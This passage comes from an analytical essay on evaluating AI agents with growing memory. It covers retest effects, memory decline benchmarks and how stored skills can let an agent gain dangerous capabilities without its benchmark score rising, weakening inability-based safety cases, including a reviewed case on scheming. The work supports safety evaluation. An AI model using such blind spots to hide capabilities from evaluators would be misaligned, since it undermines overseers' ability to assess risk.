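A cold-start curve plotted beside the warm-start curve would show a change in the model, the grader or the tools. In the worked case, the cold-start curve stays at 50% throughout.

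The gap between the two curves measures the total effect of memory, but it can mislead when expressed in points. Suppose a better model, rather than better notes, had produced the gains after month 3. The cold-start score would rise from 50% to 82% and the warm-start score from 77% to 90%. The gap would shrink from 27 points to 8, even though the agent had lost nothing from its memory.

Often the researcher doesn't know how many tasks have become lookups. It is still possible to calculate what each plausible number would imply. If a share π of the tasks are lookups that succeed with probability s, and the overall score is P, the success rate on the other tasks is

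p = (P − πs) / (1 − π).

For the score of 77% in month 3, this gives the following gains in ability since month 0.

| Assumed number of lookups | Gain if lookups succeed 95% of the time | Gain if lookups always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 0 | −0.30 |

If the logs record every use of memory and show that the agent retrieved something relevant on at most 20 tasks, its ability has risen by at least 0.9 logits. If the number of such tasks could be as high as 60, the data are compatible with no growth, and the average slope could be anything from slightly negative to 0.40 logits a month.

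These figures assume that the tasks were equally hard. Stored solutions raise the score most on tasks that the agent never used to solve, where a lookup can raise the success rate on that task by up to 95 points. Fewer than 30 such lookups could account for the whole 27-point rise, so a cautious lower bound should assume that the lookups fall on the hardest tasks.

### Retesting after a short interval

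Some of an agent's gain may come from having taken the test before. Psychologists who study ageing have the same problem, because someone who takes a memory test at 60 and again at 67 has both aged and practised. In *Implications of Short-Term Retest Effects for the Interpretation of Longitudinal Change*, Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008) measured the effect of practice by repeating tests after an average of less than a week, when people had hardly aged.

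Researchers gave 16 tests to adults aged from 18 to over 80. One group of 227 people took identical tests twice, and two other groups, of 1,021 and 205, took different versions each time. With identical items, the median gain on the 12 tests other than vocabulary was 0.30 standard deviations. Average scores on those tests were 0.024 standard deviations lower for each additional year of age, so the gain from taking the tests once before was about as large as the average difference between people twelve years apart in age. Researchers who ignored practice effects could mistake a decline for stability or even improvement.

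Using new items nearly eliminated the gain on some reasoning and memory tests, but not on tests of speed and spatial ability. In a study that retests people years apart, these differences in gain could be mistaken for different rates of ageing.

Researchers can use this design with agents. The software agent scored 35% on day 1 and 50% on day 90. Suppose it also retakes the test on day 1, with its memory of the first attempt, and scores 42%. About 7 of the 15 points could then come from exposure to the test, leaving 8 for the three months of work. Some of those 8 points may still come from looking up solutions from the agent's ordinary jobs. The subtraction also assumes that the agent's records of the first test survive until day 90.

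*Effects of Age on Time-Dependent Cognitive Change* (Salthouse, 2011) splits the change in scores between tests into a part that depends on the interval and a part that doesn't. A researcher could do the same for agents by retesting copies after different amounts of work. If copies gain 11 points after 45 days and 15 after 90, extending a straight line through those gains back to day 0 gives an estimated 7 points from having taken the test before.

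The short retest is a less certain guide to individuals. *Parameterizing Practice in a Longitudinal Measurement Burst Design to Dissociate Retest Effects* cites other work by Salthouse in which the people who gained most in the short term lost most in the long term. This finding has raised doubts about using short-term gains to correct individual results. The paper also criticizes the analysis for not properly separating sessions from the longer-term occasions they belonged to. A burst design separates them by grouping several sessions close together and repeating the group later. In *Dissociating Retest Effects from Developmental Change for Predicting Cognitive Status*, Tamburri, McDowell and MacDonald (2022) tested 304 older adults every two weeks within yearly bursts, and estimated change over weeks and over years separately. For an agent, a burst would be several tests in a row at each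 checkpoint.

Individual gains are also much noisier than scores. In Salthouse and Tucker-Drob's data, the median reliability was 0.85 for a first score but only 0.32 for the difference between two scores. Mohiyeddini gives the formula

reliability of the difference = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 2ρ₁₂) / (2 − 2ρ₁₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and ρ₁₂ is their correlation. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.75 give a difference with a reliability of only 0.40. A leaderboard of the fastest-improving agents would therefore need many more runs than a leaderboard of the best ones.

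An agent may gain little from having seen a task before. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested agents on a task immediately after they had stored it with feedback. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the success rate often rose by less than 5 points and sometimes fell. GPT-4o, by contrast, reached near-perfect scores with its stored solver, so researchers should measure how prior exposure affects each agent's score rather than assume that the agent can simply look up the answer to a repeated task.

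### Gains and losses behind one average

Dong and colleagues wanted to know what an average score over a stream of tasks leaves out, so they also tested the agents on held-out tasks and retested them on earlier tasks with later versions of the memory. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B on APIBench, which tests calls to software libraries, and on a set of engineering questions.

| Memory | APIBench, in the stream | APIBench, held out | Engineering, in the stream | Engineering, held out |
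|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 67.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Stored workflows (AWM) | 73.9% | 65.0% | 50.5% | 53.1% |
| Linked experiences and insights (G-Memory) | 80.8% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 57.3% |
| Lessons from one attempt per task (ExpeL-ST) | 70.6% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 58.3% |
| Lessons from several attempts per task (ExpeL-MT) | 82.0% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 54.2% |

On APIBench, G-Memory raised the stream score by 16 points but made no difference on held-out tasks. On the engineering questions, it raised the stream score by only 1 point and the held-out score by 7, although that difference amounts to only a few questions. The stream score can therefore overstate or understate how much the memory helps on held-out tasks. ExpeL-MT's stream scores are high partly because it attempts each task repeatedly, which would help even an agent that learned nothing useful for later tasks.

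A final average can also hide a large drop in performance during the stream. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent with stored workflows solved 51.4% of the tasks, close to the 52.9% solved by an agent without memory. But its running average had fallen 48.6 points from a peak of 100%, so it must have solved every task up to that peak. Harder tasks later in the stream may explain part of the fall, but the running averages of the other three memory systems fell by only 12 to 25 points from their peaks.

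Even a rising curve on held-out tasks can mislead. ExpeL-MT's held-out success trended upward by about 22 points over the ALFWorld stream but ended at 62.5%, below the 75% of the agent without memory. These percentages are consistent with a set of 24 tasks, which would make the final difference only three tasks. Still, a curve of this shape may show an agent recovering from harm that its own memory caused.

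Dong and colleagues calculate backward transfer, the average change in success on old tasks after t more memory updates. Gains and losses cancel out in this average. If, out of 100 old tasks, an agent now solves 10 it used to fail and fails 10 it used to solve, backward transfer is zero. They therefore also calculate forgetting, which compares the latest result on each task with the best result since the agent first attempted it. In this example, forgetting is 10%.

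Measured forgetting generally grew as the agents updated their memories, but random variation alone could produce such a rise. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time and never changes. Its best result will exceed its latest by an average of 25 percentage points after two tests and 47 after five. A longer period includes more tests, so this gap can grow even when the agent has lost nothing. Repeating each test several times and comparing success rates would reduce this bias.

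### When the curve falls

A falling curve is just as hard to interpret. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, which follows an assistant through 50 sessions of conversation. The user mentions facts such as a library membership number in the first eight sessions, and the benchmark then tests the assistant on a fixed sample of them at ten checkpoints up to session 50. Other questions cover facts that change over the sessions.

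Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of decline. Compression loses details when the agent writes or rewrites its memory. Interference occurs when a fact is still stored but similar entries, such as other people's membership numbers, crowd it out. Revision failures occur when a fact has changed and the agent gives an old version. Maintenance failures follow an operation on the agent itself, which in the experiments was a switch at session 30 to a different model for writing the memory.

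The table shows the losses for five of the ten memory systems, with GPT-6 Luna writing the memory and answering the questions.

| Memory | Compression: facts no longer stored | Interference: fall in accuracy on stored facts | Revision: changed facts answered with an old version | Maintenance: extra facts lost after the change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full record | 0% | 37 points | 54% | none |
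| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Summary plus the latest session | 97% | 17 points | 4% | none |
| MemoryOS, which files topics and a user profile | 0% | 22 points | 85% | none |

No system does best on every measure, and some figures should be read with caution. The summary that also keeps the latest session has lost almost every fact from the early sessions, so its interference score is based on the few that remain. The running summary's loss after the change of model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50 points across 18 conversation histories.

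Some systems depend heavily on which model writes the memory. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, the notebook lost 76% of the facts instead of 9%. In one case, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. When the agent was later asked for the user's favourite cosmetics brand, it eventually named brands that the user's friends liked.

To find where a failure arises, Zhu and colleagues repeat the same question under three conditions. In the first, the agent works normally. In the second, an ideal search hands it the relevant entries from its own memory, including misleading ones. In the third, it receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, again with the misleading ones. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies, the total error splits into three parts:

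1 − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + (1 − A₃).

A memory system can fail to find what its memory holds, fail to store information in usable form, or fail to use it. For example, a user's budgeting app works with ZephyrBank and a friend's app works with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's app, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. The ideal search corrected three of them, but the other three needed the original conversation because they had dropped ZephyrBank or its link to the app. The same wrong answer needed different repairs. Zhu and colleagues treat the three kinds of failure as a guide to the likely fault, not as proof of its cause.

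The third condition also helps show whether the agent has lost ability. Given clean evidence, GPT-6 Luna failed on at most 1% of questions at session 8 and 2% to 3% at session 50, so most of the decline came from the information it received. Systems that discard or distort facts have damaged memory, but for systems that keep everything, it is more accurate to say that the questions have become harder.

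When a model reads the entire conversation record, the memory can't lose anything, but accuracy can still fall. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the fixed facts fell from 93% at session 8 to 8% at session 50, while GPT-6 Luna's fell from 100% to 94%. The questions didn't change, but finding an answer among 50 sessions is harder than among eight. In a measurement model, this change in difficulty is item parameter drift, and it affected GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, far more.

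As a history grows, some questions come to require a different skill. Counting the versions of a changing fact, for example, turns from simple recall into a long tally. Zhu and colleagues tested this in longer histories of 200 sessions, with questions such as how many coworking spaces the user had used. Given the full record, GPT-6 Luna counted correctly 92% of the time when there were six versions and 6% when there were 30. With 30 versions, it still named the current one 83% of the time.

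AgingBench tests recall, which includes finding stored facts, so a failed search is a real decline in the agent as a whole. Its conversations are synthetic and nearly all the correct answers are names or numbers, so it gives little indication of whether the agent would also get worse at repairing software.

If the software agent's score fell, the company could first rerun the saved day-1 checkpoint. If that checkpoint scores as before, the memory is probably the cause, and the company can empty it or supply the original records to see which restores the score. If the score also fell on unfamiliar tasks, that would suggest the agent has lost general lessons, and so some of its ability, even though its weights are the same.

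## When does this matter for a claim that an agent lacks a dangerous capability?

Developers sometimes justify releasing an AI system by arguing that it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. This inability argument is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example in which a developer names several capability red lines and presents evidence that the system crosses none of them. Much of that evidence consists of low test scores. If the system is an agent whose memory grows, a low score on day 1 supports the claim for day 90 only under further assumptions, some of which amount to measurement invariance.

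### The argument, premise by premise

For an agent tested at several checkpoints, the argument has four premises.

1. The benchmark represents the dangerous task, so an agent able to do the task would reach a certain threshold score.
2. The agent scores below the threshold at every checkpoint tested.
3. The threshold means the same thing at each of those checkpoints.
4. The result also covers dangerous tasks outside the benchmark and checkpoints after the last test.

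From these the developer concludes that the agent lacks the capability.

The first premise is mainly a matter of validity, and it fails if the benchmark doesn't test the dangerous capability at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on the capabilities central to losing control of an AI system, such as self-replication. If the threshold comes from human results, the first premise also needs invariance between people and agents, since the same score must indicate the same competence in both. The second premise only records what happened, so it needs no invariance. The third is measurement invariance applied to one point on the scale. The fourth also needs invariance, because it assumes that the relation between score and ability holds for tasks and checkpoints that nobody has tested.

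Full invariance is more than the argument needs, because a score that is too high can't produce a false claim of inability. Let C mean that the agent can do the dangerous task, S its score, K the threshold and t the checkpoint. The argument requires

P(S < K | C, t) ≤ ε for every t,

where ε is a small probability. In words, a capable agent must rarely score below the threshold, whichever day it takes the test. If memory makes the benchmark easier and leaves the dangerous task as hard as before, this condition still holds. It can fail if memory makes the dangerous task easier but leaves the benchmark as hard as before.

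For example, suppose that in the one-parameter model every benchmark item has a difficulty of 0 and the dangerous task has a difficulty of 4. An agent that scores 75% has an ability of 1.1 and a 5% chance of completing the dangerous task. If a saved procedure lowers that task's difficulty to 1, the agent's chance rises to 52%, but its benchmark score stays at 75%.

Such a change also makes a low score weaker evidence that an agent lacks the capability. Suppose that on day 1 an incapable agent scores below the threshold 95% of the time and a capable one does so 5% of the time. An incapable agent is then 19 times as likely as a capable one to score low. If a capable agent scores low half the time by day 90, the ratio falls to 1.9, and a low score is very weak evidence of inability.

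### A published template and the current frameworks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from scenarios of harm, such as a system that lets an amateur find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a junior professional could. They then choose proxy tasks that evaluators can run safely and on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. Here the proxies are security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string of characters. Ideally, the score thresholds come from experiments in which people of different skill levels attempt the same exercises without the system. The proxies and thresholds are adequate only if a low score implies that the scenario is not a concern.

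The template requires evaluators to bring out the system's best performance by adding tools, agent software and extra training until further effort brings little improvement. It also requires a protocol for revising the safety case when circumstances change. It doesn't discuss memory that an agent builds up in use, but its definition of a realistic setting includes the practical and typical enhancements people may use with the system. A well-stocked skill library is arguably one of these. An evaluator who tests only with an empty memory may therefore underestimate what the agent can do after three months of work.

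Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an inability argument for accepting risk. If a model reaches none of the listed capability levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Google tests models with suitable agent software and computing power, to reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. It also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning if a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It reassesses a later version if the model has become materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier justification. It checks for such gains after each round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training.

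OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better agent software may later bring out more capability. OpenAI also documents foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. Further training, riskier integrations or a serious incident can prompt a new assessment, and every six months the company decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

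Most of these triggers concern changes to a model. OpenAI's wording on integrations might cover a new skill library, and Google's tests could include one. But growth in an agent's memory is not itself a trigger if the model stays the same, so the software agent could run from day 1 to day 90 without setting off any triggers except the calendar-based ones.

For the strongest models, the inability argument is already failing in some areas. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of use. Anthropic allows a case against sabotage by AI systems to rest heavily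 on capability limits at first, but expects to need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The argument is therefore likely to last longest for weaker models, which are also the ones that summaries of past repairs seemed to help in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Much can depend on how the system is defined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its agent software, tools and long-term memory. They judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills on the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. Google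 DeepMind had extended the case to immediate successors within four months, but hadn't tied that limit to anything measurable. The reviewers were unsure whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research, in which case these gaps would matter less.

### What the score is for

How much a changed item matters depends on what the score is used for. Borsboom distinguishes between comparing the averages of groups, studying how variables are related within a group, and selecting individuals. Biases that cancel out or affect everyone in a group equally may do little harm in research on groups, but they can still cause a patient to be misdiagnosed. Borsboom therefore sets the strictest standard for decisions about individuals.

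An inability argument supports a decision about an individual system. Even if a benchmark is accurate on average across a thousand agents, that isn't enough if it fails to detect that this one can do the dangerous task.

If the question is whether a specific agent can complete a specific task with the memory it has, looking up the solution counts as a full success, because the consequences are the same as if the agent had worked it out. An evaluator who discounted the success because it came from memory would understate the risk.

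The same score is often also used to estimate how the agent would do on tasks outside the benchmark, or to forecast what it will be able to do later. For these uses, it matters how the agent succeeded or failed. A retrieved solution is little evidence that the agent could do a task the solution doesn't fit, so if lookups have changed what the benchmark measures, the score may no longer support conclusions about other tasks. When people retake a test, their scores may similarly lose some predictive value, though the evidence is mixed.

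Borsboom also warns against blindly removing biased items, because doing so can make the total score more biased and leave part of the construct untested. The risk is greater on a safety benchmark, because the items for which the agent has a saved solution show what it has learned to do. If an evaluator drops them as contaminated, the new capability may disappear from the results.

### Errors in both directions

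A harmless task can show how an evaluator might overestimate or underestimate what an agent can do. Suppose a museum wants to know whether an agent can convert an archive of documents from a discontinued word processor. The agent has to list the files, decode their format, restore accents and symbols, rebuild the links between documents, and check the result. If any step fails, the conversion fails.

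The museum's benchmark has 4 tasks on decoding and 96 on the other four steps. On day 1, the agent succeeds at 5% of the decoding tasks and 70% of the others. The museum regards any agent that scores below 75% as unable to do the job. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the agent's chance of converting the archive in one attempt is 0.7⁴ × 0.05, or about 1%.

The table also shows two possible outcomes on day 90. In one, the agent has saved answers to 40 of the tasks that don't involve decoding, and all of these answers are specific to the benchmark's documents. In the other, it has saved a program that decodes the format. Both kinds of memory work 95% of the time.

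| | Benchmark score | Chance of converting the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 67% | 1% |
| Day 90, with 40 saved answers | 77% | 1% |
| Day 90, with a saved decoding program | 71% | 23% |

The saved answers make the agent look more capable than it is. Its score passes the threshold, but the saved answers don't help with the museum's own files. In a safety evaluation, this would be a false alarm, which might lead to needless restrictions or make people take the next alarm less seriously.

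The decoding program causes the opposite and more dangerous error. It completes the one step that used to stop the agent, making it 19 times as likely to convert the archive. Over ten independent attempts, the agent's chance of at least one success rises from 11% to 92%. But the benchmark score rises by less than 4 points and stays below the threshold. If the museum runs each task once, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of more than 6 points, so the rise would look like chance. If outdated notes had also lowered success on the other steps from 70% to 66%, the score would have stayed at 67%, but the agent would still have had an 18% chance of converting the archive on any one attempt.

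Goemans and colleagues note a related weakness in adding up scores within or between sets of tasks. Because skills interact, the total may not represent everything a system can do in the real world.

Memory can also hide an ability that the agent has. This happened with the changed calendar tool and may have happened to the strongest models with the summaries of past repairs. A user can empty an agent's memory or give it better instructions, so a claim that the agent lacks a capability has to hold in those cases too. If the cold-start score is higher than the warm-start score, the claim should be based on the cold-start score.

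### Can a safety case ignore constructs?

A safety engineer could reply that a safety case doesn't depend on which construct a benchmark measures. Harm comes from what the whole system does, so evaluators should test the agent with all its memory and tools, and they needn't determine whether it succeeded by reasoning or by retrieval.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. They examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The software around the model made all the important decisions, such as when to retry a failed request, and the grader checked the form of the answer but not whether the records were correct. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then let the models make the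 decisions and graded the records for correctness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models.

When the software around a model makes the decisions that a benchmark is meant to test, Zhang and colleagues accept two fixes. The evaluator can give those decisions back to the model or relabel the score as the whole system's performance. The safety engineer's approach amounts to the second fix, which is legitimate.

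But a relabelled score supports a narrower conclusion. The original scores were almost identical, so they couldn't show how differently the models would perform once the software stopped making the decisions. (The two zeros may overstate the difference, because weak models also had trouble writing out the full set of records.) Similarly, an agent's score on tasks that its memory fits gives little indication of how it will do on other tasks.

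An inability argument needs this kind of extrapolation because it covers a whole class of tasks, and a test contains only some of them. To extend the test results to the rest of the class, an evaluator needs a reason to think that the tested and untested tasks depend on the same ability. That shared ability is a construct, even if it is never named in the safety case. Goemans and colleagues rely on one when they choose proxy tasks because they correlate with the dangerous capability.

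Even for a single task, 60 failures in a row don't show that an agent can't succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 5% will fail 60 attempts in a row about one time in 20.

For an agent with memory, one success may be enough. Suppose the archive agent recognises when it has decoded a file correctly and saves the program that did it. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that it has acquired the program after n attempts is

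1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This comes to 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Real attempts may all fail for the same reason, which would make the process slower. Still, 45 attempts could take a day or more than a year depending on how busy the agent is, so the number of months since the last test is a poor guide to whether its result still holds. An alert threshold based on the average score may not help either, because it gives warning only if the score rises before the agent becomes dangerous. The decoding program made the archive agent far more capable without bringing its score up to the threshold.

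The safety engineer's reply does work if evaluators can test every task of concern directly and the developer freezes the memory afterwards, because the argument then doesn't have to cover other tasks or later checkpoints. But freezing the memory stops the agent from learning from its work, and evaluators can't safely test the most dangerous tasks directly.

### What an evaluator should report

Evaluators should first report which agent they tested, giving the model version, instructions and tools, a saved copy of the memory, and whether the memory was frozen. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) shows that an agent may accumulate more than a memory file, including workflow rules, skills, files shared between agents, caches, and adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that memories, search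 indexes and learned skills can keep the influence of an update after somebody removes its source. Deleting one skill may therefore not return the agent to its day-1 state, so restoring the day-1 checkpoint is safer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends dating each piece of evidence and linking it automatically to earlier versions, which would also show which checkpoint produced each score.

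For each test item, the report should state whether the agent's memory contains the item, a close variant or a procedure that fits it, and whether the agent retrieved any of these during the test. Checking the agent's own test history isn't enough, because its memory may have come from another agent.

The evaluator should report cold-start and warm-start scores for the same model and tools, with several runs of each. Separate scores for familiar tasks, related new tasks and unrelated new tasks show how far the result extends. The safety claim should use the highest score the agent achieves in any realistic state.

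Evaluators should report changes in individual items as well as the average, and group the items by the step of the dangerous task that each one tests. In the museum's case, the average hid a rise in decoding success from 5% to 95%. On day 1, the agent would solve three or more of the four decoding tasks about once in 2,000 tests, so even a single run on day 90 would probably reveal the saved program. If failure at any one step makes the whole task fail, a separate threshold for each critical step is also better than a single threshold for the average.

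Finally, the report should name the conditions that trigger a retest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the principle that an agent's accumulated state should continue to satisfy the properties that evaluators validated before deployment. It advises developers to keep memory checkpoints so that they can return the agent to an earlier state. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a draft European standard that would let a provider treat changes from continued learning as planned maintenance, provided that it documents the changes and the expected performance in advance. A developer could fix its retest triggers in advance in the same way. The evidence here suggests five:

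- a change to the model, instructions, agent software or tools;
- the arrival of memory or skills from another agent;
- the first logged success at a critical step that the agent used to fail;
- a set number of attempts at such a step since the last test;
- a fixed date, in case the logs miss something.

The developer can use the formula for the archive agent to calculate how many attempts to allow before a retest. If the developer accepts at most a 10% chance that the agent has acquired the missing step, an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts may make two attempts, and one that succeeds on 0.1% may make 105.
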